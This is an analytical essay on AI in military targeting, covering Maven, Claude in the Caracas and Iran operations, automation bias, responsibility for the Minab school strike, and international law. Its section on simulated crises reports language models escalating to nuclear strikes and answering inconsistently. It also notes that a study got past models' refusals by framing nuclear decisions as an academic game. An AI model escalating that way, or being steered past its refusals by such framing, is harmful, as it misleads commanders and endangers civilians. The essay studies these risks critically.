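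The Air Force itself judged the plans in DASH 3. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the assessors judged or whether they knew which ones came from software. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and people in general, and Henley gives no scores for the weaker tools.

Ohlund acknowledged other limits. The organisers had deliberately given participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details that the best software retained. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all the data so its software could read it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations, and proposing courses of action is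 only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

These results are good evidence that software can draft options faster, and sometimes better, than stressed people facing unfamiliar problems. They are less relevant to a raid like the one in Caracas, which specialists had months to prepare.

### Confident false statements

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one. Researchers call such mistakes hallucinations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article under the name of a real author. The mistake isn't apparent from the wording, so an officer who doesn't look up the original document has little chance of catching it.

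The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported such errors in the DASH 2 tests. The organisers of DASH 3 watched for them and saw none, though Ohlund warned that models without training on military jargon and acronyms remain a risk. Developers can reduce the problem by telling a model to answer only from documents that people have checked, as they did in the exercise. This works best when the documents contain the answer. But planners also ask questions that no document can settle, such as whether a president's guards will fight, and a model may answer those just as fluently.

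Image-recognition software makes a different kind of error, such as mistaking a tree for a truck. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and human analysts about 84%. Newer versions may well be better, but at those rates the software made two and a half times as many mistakes as the analysts. Adding a language model can hide how uncertain an identification is. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a blurred shape knows to check it, but one who only reads that there are three launchers at the site can't tell that the image was blurred.

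### Old or wrong data

Even a model that never invents anything will repeat the mistakes in its sources. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the model's summary will probably do the same. If five reports copied the same old entry, the model may present them as five sources that agree.

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab may have begun with an error of this kind. Iran says the attack killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Trump administration first blamed Iran, without providing evidence, and later said it was investigating. The Washington Post reported that the school was on an American target list. According to Global Security Review, flawed intelligence was the likely cause, and people had checked the strike against satellite images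 before approving it.

When Chatham House wrote in March, nobody had confirmed whether AI helped select the school. GZERO Media cites the case as an example of people blaming AI without evidence that anyone used it. An out-of-date list would have been just as dangerous on paper. The political scientist Jon Lindsay points out in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* that intelligence mistakes led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Software could make such an error worse by copying it into many plans before anyone looks at the site again. It could also help prevent such errors if staff used it to compare old entries with recent images.

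An enemy can also deliberately supply false data. During the Vietnam War, a US system called Igloo White fed intelligence into a central computer to direct airstrikes on North Vietnamese supply lines. Lindsay notes that Vietnamese decoys often misled it.

### Do people accept what the machine suggests?

A careful reviewer could catch many of these errors, but automation bias makes people less likely to check. It has contributed to deaths before. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles helped cause two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn write that the crews' practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

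The same researchers ran the largest experiment on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

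People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Confidence in their own ability also affected how often people switched. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong.

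These rates combine people who followed good advice with people who followed bad advice, so they measure reliance on AI and not the harm it does. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

Kahn and colleagues addressed both problems. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed it in switching to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These figures include the roughly half of trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background. The cadets also paid more attention to whether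 the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, knew more about AI than the civilians and took the test three years later. The cadets were students identifying pictures of aircraft, not officers who had worked for weeks without enough sleep.

Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that people ignore good AI advice more often than they accept bad advice looks less secure. They report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure appears to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so nearly everyone who received correct advice would otherwise have had to reject it, even though the cadets had identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice.

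Better software may not solve the problem, because people have little reason to check a program that has already given them many good answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Reliance on AI is sometimes official policy. The Israeli army approved the use of Lavender's lists despite a reported error rate of 10%, accepting those mistakes in advance. Training officers to be more sceptical would have done little good unless the army also gave them time to check the lists and permission to disagree with them.

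### Approving plans at the machine's pace

In the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A person who spent a minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one tool's output. The Air Force said the software was about as accurate as people overall. It also said that only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, but that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. If a tool with 70% validity offered 300 plans for a problem, about 90 would be invalid. Staff would have to find those or trust the software to rank the valid plans first.

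Horowitz and Kahn's experiment provides some evidence that pressure makes people rely more on advice. In the harder rounds, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after getting the AI's advice. The researchers made the rounds harder in more than one way, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear.

Competition may prevent commanders from slowing down. David Leslie, a professor quoted on the website of the British radio station Coast FM, said a "race for speed" was driving the adoption of these systems. RUSI similarly warns that as the tools become routine, armed forces may sacrifice human consideration for speed. The pace of the strikes on Iran does not show whether this happened there, because staff had prepared hundreds of the targets in advance.

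In principle, planning teams could use the time that software saves to check its work. If a tool drafts in one minute what used to take 19, a team could spend the other 18 looking for mistakes and still finish on schedule. Commanders who use all of the saved time to strike sooner give up that safeguard, and it is harder for them to spend time checking when the enemy is also using AI.

### Do language models escalate?

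AI advice can be factually accurate and still lead a commander to use more force than the situation needs. Researchers have studied this mainly by having language models play countries in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues started much of this work in 2024, and later studies use newer models and more detailed scenarios.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in a simulation. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an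 accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and strikes made the opponent back down only 25% of the time.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
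|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by simulated accident |

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level much more often under deadlines, in every game with a time limit compared with 17% of open-ended games. In one timed game, it chose nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out war. A developer who tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained.

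The 95% figure probably overstates how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because Payne counts every action at or above the tactical level, including threats of larger strikes. The setting also encouraged aggression. The models were competing to win, one leader's profile described a tolerance for risk, and some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions.

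A much larger test found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models, including newer versions of Claude and Gemini, 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons, but every model chose to use them in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never chose to.

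The difference between the two studies suggests that the format matters at least as much as the model. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, while Payne's models played a long contest against a rival. Wording matters too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same game in different languages. Jensen and colleagues report that some of them recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several of the models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, so Touchent's paper presents the decision as a move in an academic game. Results from such games may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would respond to a plain request from an officer.

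Inconsistency may be a more practical problem for commanders than aggression. In Jensen and colleagues' test, a model answered each escalation question five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation, with reasons, and would not know that asking again might produce a different one.

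People also escalate and disagree with each other. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so their results can't show whether the models are more dangerous than the experts who would otherwise give the advice. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China, but it covered one scenario and used older models. None of these researchers test the most likely arrangement, in which a model drafts options and a group of officers argues about them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model would probably influence those decisions through such drafts.

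### Does the organisation matter more than the software?

Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who teaches at Georgia Tech, argues that the results of military AI depend mostly on the people and organisations using it. He developed the argument with Avi Goldfarb in an International Security article, which Georgia Tech (2022) summarised. They divide a decision into prediction (using existing data to fill in what is missing) and judgment (deciding what to predict and what to do about it). In Caracas, working out where Maduro would sleep on a particular night would be prediction, while deciding whether capturing him was worth dozens of deaths would be judgment.

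A Brookings piece argues that machines may be able to replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful. In war, problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data is scarce. The piece therefore predicts that AI will create more work for people, who have to choose which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and which to act on. Lindsay (2023) adds a historical reason for caution, which is that armed forces had more trouble coordinating their work as they came to depend more on information systems.

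Some of the evidence supports Lindsay. The best tool in DASH 3 depended on people who had prepared its data, and the West Point cadets were less easily misled than civilians who received the same advice. Lindsay also thinks Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain the civilian deaths in Gaza better than automation bias does. Lindsay's argument is a useful answer to commentators who credited Claude with the capture of Maduro. American forces spent years learning to find people, plan raids to kill or capture them and analyse what they collected, and another country could not acquire that experience by buying the same software.

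Lindsay's article states that the military used Claude with Maven for real-time targeting in both Iran and Venezuela, but nobody has established this for Venezuela.

The argument is also hard to disprove, because people always buy the software, set the rules and approve the strike, so almost any failure can count as an organisational one. In the Coast FM article, the military targeting researcher Craig Jones instead describes AI as "more like an infrastructure" than a tool, one that changes how an organisation makes decisions. Language models make it harder to keep prediction separate from judgment. For example, a ranked list of targets already reflects a view of what the war is for. An officer with time to think can reject that view, but may adopt it without noticing when there are 300 plans to approve.

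## Who is responsible when AI helps choose a target?

When an officer spends only a few seconds approving a target that software proposed, commentators worry that nobody has really decided to attack it. The officer and the company that made the software can then blame each other. Officials and suppliers usually reply that a person always makes the final decision. That may well be true of American strikes so far, but the person may still have lacked the time or information to decide well.

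Causing a death is different from deserving blame for it. A careful driver might kill a child who runs into the road, but most people would not blame the driver. The debate about military AI is mostly about blame, which depends on what people knew and what they could have done differently.

### Who could have acted differently

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that Palantir's Maven system is a "support tool" and that responsibility for how people use its output must remain "with the military organisation". The Ghanaian site MyJoyOnline republished the interview. The BBC asked what would happen if hurried commanders told their staff to approve whatever Maven suggested. Mosley said that was a question for the military customers, who decide who is allowed to make each decision. The Pentagon declined to tell the BBC who would be responsible if something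 went wrong.

Mosley is right that Palantir doesn't write its customers' rules, but the company helps design what their staff see. For example, a program could show the date of the last check beside each target, or block a target from a strike list if its record is ten years old.

| Candidate | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | What the screen shows, and the intelligence behind it if there is time to read it | Question or reject a target |
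| Commander | How fast staff are working and how much they check | Slow down, order new checks, refuse a strike |
| State | The aims of the war, and how many people it employs to prevent mistakes | Policy, staffing, investigations, whether to fight |
| Software supplier, such as Palantir | How the program ranks targets and displays doubtful data | Design, warnings, training |
| Model maker, such as Anthropic | The model's general weaknesses, but not what military users ask it | Testing, training, the terms of the contract |

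The model maker is furthest from any particular strike. The federal court in California found that Anthropic could not read military users' prompts, so the company could hardly have corrected a bad answer. It could still deserve blame if it sold a model it knew was unfit for the work.

Commanders and governments also decide how much the software has to do. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says armed forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not show whether hitting more targets wins a war. O'Connor also reports that, according to former officials, the software largely worked as programmed, but the people using it may have been unable to keep up. If so, much of the blame belongs to whoever decided how fast those users had to work.

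### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody on such a list may deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could predict its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer answers for defects, and the operator answers for ignoring the instructions.
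3. A machine that goes on learning while people use it changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it.
4. Such a machine will therefore sometimes do things for which it is not fair to blame anybody.

The third premise does not quite describe Claude, because its developers train it before release and it does not retrain itself as officers use it. A weaker version still applies, since nobody can predict everything a large language model will write.

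Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. He started from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and then considered who that could be.

The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong people, and a truly autonomous machine makes choices they did not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its victims, and the more autonomous the machine, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. The machine itself cannot suffer, so Sparrow thinks nobody can really punish it. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

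Sparrow's argument is probably weakest on the commander. Someone who releases a dangerous animal in a crowded street is to blame for the injuries, even without knowing whom it will bite. A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon takes the same kind of risk. Sparrow could answer that the commander is then guilty of recklessness, not of choosing to kill those particular soldiers. Whether the argument succeeds depends largely on whether blame for taking the risk is enough.

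The argument applies less well to decision-support systems, because a person sees the target before anyone attacks it. The officer can compare the proposed target with other evidence without predicting what the software will do or knowing how it works, much as they could check a tip from an unreliable informant. If the officer could have checked and didn't, there is no gap in responsibility.

But this answer assumes that checking is possible. Officers can compare a building with recent photographs, but a rating like Lavender's is much harder to check. An officer with no time and no access to the original intelligence has little more control over the choice than Sparrow's commander does.

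### When approval becomes a formality

The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that commanders remain answerable for relying on a tool, whether a map, a radar or a language model. This rule is sensible because without it, an armed force could avoid blame by buying software that nobody understood. It also gives commanders a reason to ask how often a system is wrong before they use it.

Elke Schwarz told the BBC that valuing speed and scale leaves very little time for "meaningful verification", and that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. Experiments on automation bias give this some support. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender had formal authority to reject the names but did not have to look at the evidence.

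Blaming only that officer would be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. A rule that a human must approve every strike could therefore protect the organisation better than it protects civilians.

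When approval at one level is a formality, someone at another level may still have made the decision. In Gaza, senior officers accepted a list with a known error rate and set how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. They made those decisions in advance for thousands of people at once, and they had more time to think than the officer at the screen. Responsibility moved up to these senior officers, and an inquiry that looked only for the person who pressed the button would miss them.

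### A human in the loop

"A human in the loop" normally means that a system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system can attack by itself, but a supervisor can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene after activation. These terms describe the person's role in the process, not what the person knows, so an officer who approves every suggestion after one second still counts as "in the loop".

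The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", in 2013. Its supporters define it differently, but they generally agree that people must understand a use of force and be able to change or stop it, not merely approve it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more exact definition in 2018, with two conditions. First, the whole system, including its human staff, must respond to the reasons that ought to matter, such as the presence of children. Second, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. An attack could meet the second condition but not the first, for instance if a well-trained commander approved it using outdated data.

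The US uses different wording in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A person might exercise judgment by deciding where and when to switch on a missile-defence system, without approving each shot. This wording allows for weapons that must react faster than people can, but its weakness is that the directive does not say how much judgment is enough.

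The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, though senior officials must normally review them before development and again before the military fields them. Defense One describes Pentagon policy as stricter than this, stating that it requires humans to select every target.

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Press reports in 2026 about Maven and the school strike in Iran mention no later version, but they say too little about the directive to rule one out. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that in March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. Hudson mainly objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that gravely harms civilians.

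The directive covers weapon systems, and a program that proposes targets is not a weapon. When an officer approves a building from Maven's list and a ship fires a missile at its coordinates, a human has selected the target. The strike could satisfy the directive even if nobody had looked at a photograph of the building in ten years.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Something close to this seems to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The death toll is uncertain. In March, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) put it at 165 or more. A United Nations fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives this as the total, while The New Arab's *US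 ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives it as the number of children and lists 14 teachers in addition.

The school was next to, or possibly inside, a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone who compared recent images with older ones could have seen that the site had changed.

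A US official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment had found the US at fault. The New York Times reported that the attack relied on outdated targeting data, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that this showed the US had failed to take all feasible precautions. The findings of a full investigation reached Central Command in April, but an official quoted by Egypt Independent said the military needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

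The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. The mission concluded that the Americans were reckless because they meant to hit the building but failed to check what it was, which it called "beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says that the US "intentionally targeted" a school building, which could be misread as saying that the Americans knew children were inside.

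The White House and the State Department rejected the report. In the statements Gulf News quotes, they attack the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and accuse Iran of war crimes, but offer no other explanation of what happened at the school.

### Did AI put the school on the list?

Early reports suggested that AI was not mainly to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. It noted that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare satellite images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in selecting the target, despite widespread early claims that it had.

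The most detailed evidence came from Bloomberg in October. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its account, which relied on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

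Semafor's headline and Bloomberg's account conflict less than they seem to. If the record was wrong, Maven could have worked as intended and still recommended a school. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so its involvement in this one would be unsurprising and would not show that it caused the mistake. Maven's involvement is well reported, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it. No published evidence shows that Claude put the school on the list.

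Staff may also have ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had disregarded repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. According to The New Arab's summary, the Pentagon's target-development software contained such alerts. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note that the site was a school. If these accounts are right, staff accepted a bad recommendation from one piece of software and also overlooked a good warning in another, so telling officers to trust software less would have prevented only the first mistake.

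Time pressure on the day is only a partial explanation, since staff had prepared hundreds of the targets in advance. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new pictures of one site, 25 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one working week. That would have been little work compared with the month-long military build-up before the attack. The estimate doesn't cover targets that staff added at the last minute, and nobody has said publicly when the school was added to the list.

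### Where the blame would fall

| Explanation | Evidence | Who would be mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was out of date | Strong: reports of the US inquiry, the UN mission, satellite images | The agencies that kept the record, and officials who left known faults unrepaired |
| Staff ignored warnings to check again | Three unnamed sources | Whoever dismissed the warnings, and commanders who put speed first |
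| Staff trusted Maven too much | Unnamed people involved in the review | Commanders who set the pace and the training; Palantir as well, if its design hid the age of the data |
| Nobody checked for civilians | The same people, and Bloomberg's reporting on staff cuts | Officials who cut or sidelined the specialists |
| Maven or Claude introduced a new error | None published | The supplier or model maker, and whoever approved the software for this use |
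| Someone knew it was a school and attacked anyway | None published | Whoever ordered or knowingly approved the strike, far more seriously than in any other case |

The first four explanations could all be true, and blaming one person does not excuse another. An analyst who failed to update a record in 2017 could not have known that a missile would hit the site in 2026. The commander in 2026 could not have looked at every photograph personally, but could have asked when they were last checked. Under the first explanation, the people who maintain the database may also be responsible, though commentators on AI usually leave them out. According to The Decoder, the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the military's old target database and its delayed replacement.

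Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a result that outsiders struggle to say who is to blame, even though several of the contributors did something wrong. This idea describes Minab better than the responsibility gap does. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with cases where nobody had enough knowledge or control. At Minab, much of the necessary knowledge was available, including on Google Earth, and people had the authority to stop the strike.

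Software probably made the problem worse by passing work from one person to the next so quickly. When planners carried printouts between offices, each delay gave someone another chance to ask about the building. More software might also help. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. That might well have caught this error, but it would also give commanders another reason to assume that a person or a program had already checked the target.

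David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Even if he is right, the families would still not know from his statement which person decided, what that person saw, or who had decided that this was enough.

The Pentagon can answer much of this. According to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer in July, the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported on 13 July that US lawmakers were demanding the findings. In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*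 (2026) reports that the UN mission called for compensation and independent investigations. The US government could pay compensation without determining which officer was at fault, but blaming individuals fairly would require records of who approved the target, when, and whether an alert was on the screen.

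## What does international law require?

Commentators on the Caracas raid often treated two separate legal questions as one. The first is whether the US could lawfully send forces into Venezuela, which depends on the law on the use of force, chiefly the United Nations (UN) Charter. The second is whether those forces fought lawfully, including in any use of AI. International humanitarian law governs the fighting and applies equally to both sides, so whether a country had the right to use force doesn't affect whether it fought lawfully.

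### Was the raid lawful?

The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, writes legal briefings for members. Its paper *Der Fall „Maduro“ im Lichte des Völkerrechts* (2026) concludes that the raid broke international law. It adds that scholars in Germany and abroad have rarely condemned an operation so clearly, and lists the American Society of International Law among the critics. The paper does not represent the parliament's official view. It is dated 30 January, two weeks before the Journal report, so it does not discuss Claude.

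The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other (Article 2(4)) unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence against an armed attack. The Council had not authorised the operation to capture Maduro, and the US did not claim self-defence under the Charter. The charter of the Organization of American States, which also binds the US, prohibits intervention in another state "for any reason whatever".

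The US justified the raid as an arrest. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 5 January that the military had supported a "surgical law enforcement operation" against two fugitives American prosecutors had charged. He said the US was neither at war with Venezuela nor occupying it, and compared the raid to the seizure of Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in 1989. He also blamed Maduro for drug trafficking that he said had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans.

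The Bundestag's research service rejects each part of this argument. Drug trafficking is a crime, but international lawyers do not count it as an armed attack. A state may enforce its criminal law on another state's territory only with that state's consent. Without consent, it has to request extradition, even if that is slow. The US government used to agree, and in 1989 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that arrests abroad without consent have "no legal justification under international law aside from self-defense".

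Noriega's case is also a poor precedent. He was a military ruler rather than an elected president, Panama's national assembly had declared war on the US, and Panamanian forces had attacked American soldiers. The UN General Assembly still called the invasion a "flagrant violation of international law". The research service considers Venezuela's 2024 election obviously rigged, but international law gives no state a right to invade another to correct an election.

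The US has a stronger legal case for the trial than for the raid. Since 1886, American courts have been allowed to try defendants whom officials brought before them by force, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 1992 in the case of a kidnapped Mexican doctor. Germany's constitutional court found in 1986 that no general rule of international law prevents such trials. Prosecutors in New York can therefore prosecute Maduro without showing that the raid was lawful.

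Whether Maduro has immunity is a harder question. A serving head of state has personal immunity from the criminal courts of other countries, even for serious crimes, because prosecuting the leader would interfere with the state. The US argues that Maduro lost any claim to this immunity after the 2024 election, whose result neither the US nor the European Union recognised. The research service replies that the test is who actually controls the country, and Maduro did until his capture. If non-recognition were enough, any government could remove a foreign leader's immunity by declaring the leader illegitimate. But an American judge may well side with the administration. In 1990 a Florida court rejected Noriega's claim to immunity, ruling that recognising foreign leaders is a matter for the president.

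Even if the US wins that argument, it will have established only that a court may try Maduro, not that the US was allowed to bomb Caracas. Venezuela's consent might have made the bombing legal, but Delcy Rodríguez, who took over as interim president, insisted that Maduro was still the country's only president.

The Charter's ban on force applies whether staff planned the operation with a language model or on paper. Better software could have reduced the number of deaths without making the raid lawful. AI would matter to this first question if, for example, a government claimed self-defence because a program had warned of an imminent attack. The quality of the warning would then be part of the legal case. The US government made no such claim about Venezuela.

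Governments were more cautious than the scholars. Switzerland's foreign ministry said on 7 January that both the attack and the capture had broken international law. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the legal assessment "complex". The research service reports that many scholars think states have a duty to name such violations, though no international court has confirmed it. It adds that customary law develops from what states do and accept, so other governments could later cite silence about Caracas as agreement.

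### Which rules applied to the fighting

An armed conflict between states begins when one uses military force against another, however briefly and whatever either government calls it. The Bundestag's research service concludes that humanitarian law therefore applied in Caracas. This is why Maduro can at least argue for prisoner-of-war status, which an American court granted to Noriega.

The American label would make the second question harder for the US to answer. Soldiers in an armed conflict may attack enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, while police officers making an arrest may kill only when necessary to protect life. If the raid really had been a police operation, the US would have to justify each death among Maduro's guards, and the bombing of air-defence sites, by that much stricter standard.

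The main treaty on targeting is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Venezuela is a party to it, but the US signed it and never ratified it. American forces in Caracas therefore had to follow customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally observe them and accept them as law. Much of the Protocol is customary law.

| Rule | Articles in the Protocol | Does it bind the US? |
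|---|---|---|
| Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Yes, as custom |
| Proportionality: do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51(5)(b), 57 | Yes, as custom |
| Precautions: do what is feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm | 57(1) and (2) | Yes, as custom, though the US disputes some details |
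| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | 57(3) | The Red Cross says yes, the US says no |
| Review new weapons before using them | 36 | Disputed as custom; the US does it as its own policy |

These rules don't mention AI, but they apply to the people who plan and order an attack, whatever sources of information they use. If Claude only summarised intercepted calls for the planners of the Caracas operation, using it was no more unlawful than using an interpreter, provided somebody checked the passages on which an attack depended.

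### What a commander has to check

Suppose a mobile air-defence radar is parked beside a block of 12 flats. Helicopters will pass at two in the morning, and the commander wants to destroy the radar first. A program estimates that the proposed bomb would kill three civilians.

The commander first needs to know that the vehicle is a radar and that it is still there. Article 52 defines a military objective by the advantage its destruction offers "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so an afternoon photograph may not be enough for a vehicle that can move. The estimate of civilian deaths does not help with this, because the program would produce the same figure for a bomb dropped on a water truck.

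The program may have reached its figure of three expected deaths by multiplying 12 flats by an average household of 2.5 people and giving each of the 30 residents a 10% chance of dying. If families have since taken in relatives who fled fighting elsewhere, there might be 60 people inside and six expected deaths. A commander can ask how old the household data is, or whether anyone has looked at the building this week, without understanding the code.

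The same average can also describe very different dangers. Three expected deaths might mean that the blast will probably kill the few people nearest the window, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that the whole block collapses and kills all 30. The Protocol contains no formula for such a risk, but a commander who knows about it cannot treat the two cases as the same.

The law then requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the "concrete and direct military advantage" of destroying the radar. That advantage is large if the radar could guide missiles at helicopters full of soldiers, but small if the helicopters could take another valley. There is no accepted ratio of civilian deaths to military gain, so a program that labels a strike "proportionate" is applying one that somebody chose. A fixed allowance of civilian deaths, like the one the Israeli army reportedly set in Gaza, can't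 replace the comparison, because the military advantage differs between attacks.

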